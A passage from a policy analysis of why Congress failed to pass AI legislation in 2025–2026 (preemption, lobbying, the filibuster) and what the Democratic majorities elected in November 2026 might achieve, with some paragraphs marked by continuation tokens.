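Real disagreement explains most of the failure to legislate in 2025 and 2026. Preemption split Republicans and set Democrats against the industry, as it had in the privacy debate. ArcaMax also reports that Republicans were not united behind Cruz's earlier push for light regulation. The opponents of preemption included state officials and conservative family groups, who had no commercial interest in keeping companies under stricter rules.

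Lobbying contributed to that disagreement. Fewer states and safety groups would have opposed a bill that required audits and left state laws in place, but companies and the White House would have had less reason to accept it. The industry wanted one of the bills to pass, but its insistence on overriding state laws made all of them harder to pass. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) also describes the White House as sceptical of strict requirements. Trump's officials had their own reasons for that view, including competition with China, so it is hard to say how much of it came from companies.

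Disagreement was enough to block AI legislation in Congress because of how Congress is designed. California, New York and Illinois dealt with the same companies and technology, and all three passed laws. None of the three has a filibuster, and Democrats controlled all three governments. As with privacy, the comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because states do not have to decide whether federal law should preempt state law.

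The speed of the technology was a minor obstacle for Congress. AI changed just as quickly for the states, which wrote broad duties and left the details to companies' own frameworks. Speed mattered more because it made the positions Cruz and OpenAI had held in 2025 out of date by September 2026, which gave negotiators only a few weeks to agree on a text before members left to campaign.

### What Democratic majorities can do

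Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and gaining more than two dozen House districts, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Hashim wrote the next morning that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

With 56 votes, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. But Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member voted, overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 House Republicans. The election changed the Senate but not the president, so in Krehbiel's terms, a bill much stricter than Trump wants is still inside the gridlock interval.

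Hashim still expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid angering the new majority, and that Trump may sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier. The prediction about the companies is plausible, since OpenAI had moved in that direction before the election, but the one about Trump is much less certain.

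Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Sanders and Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, want to restrict superintelligence and halt new data centres. Scott Peters, a California moderate who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, calls the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". House Democrats have considered creating a select committee on AI with subpoena power, but members of the committees that already oversee AI may be reluctant to share jurisdiction.
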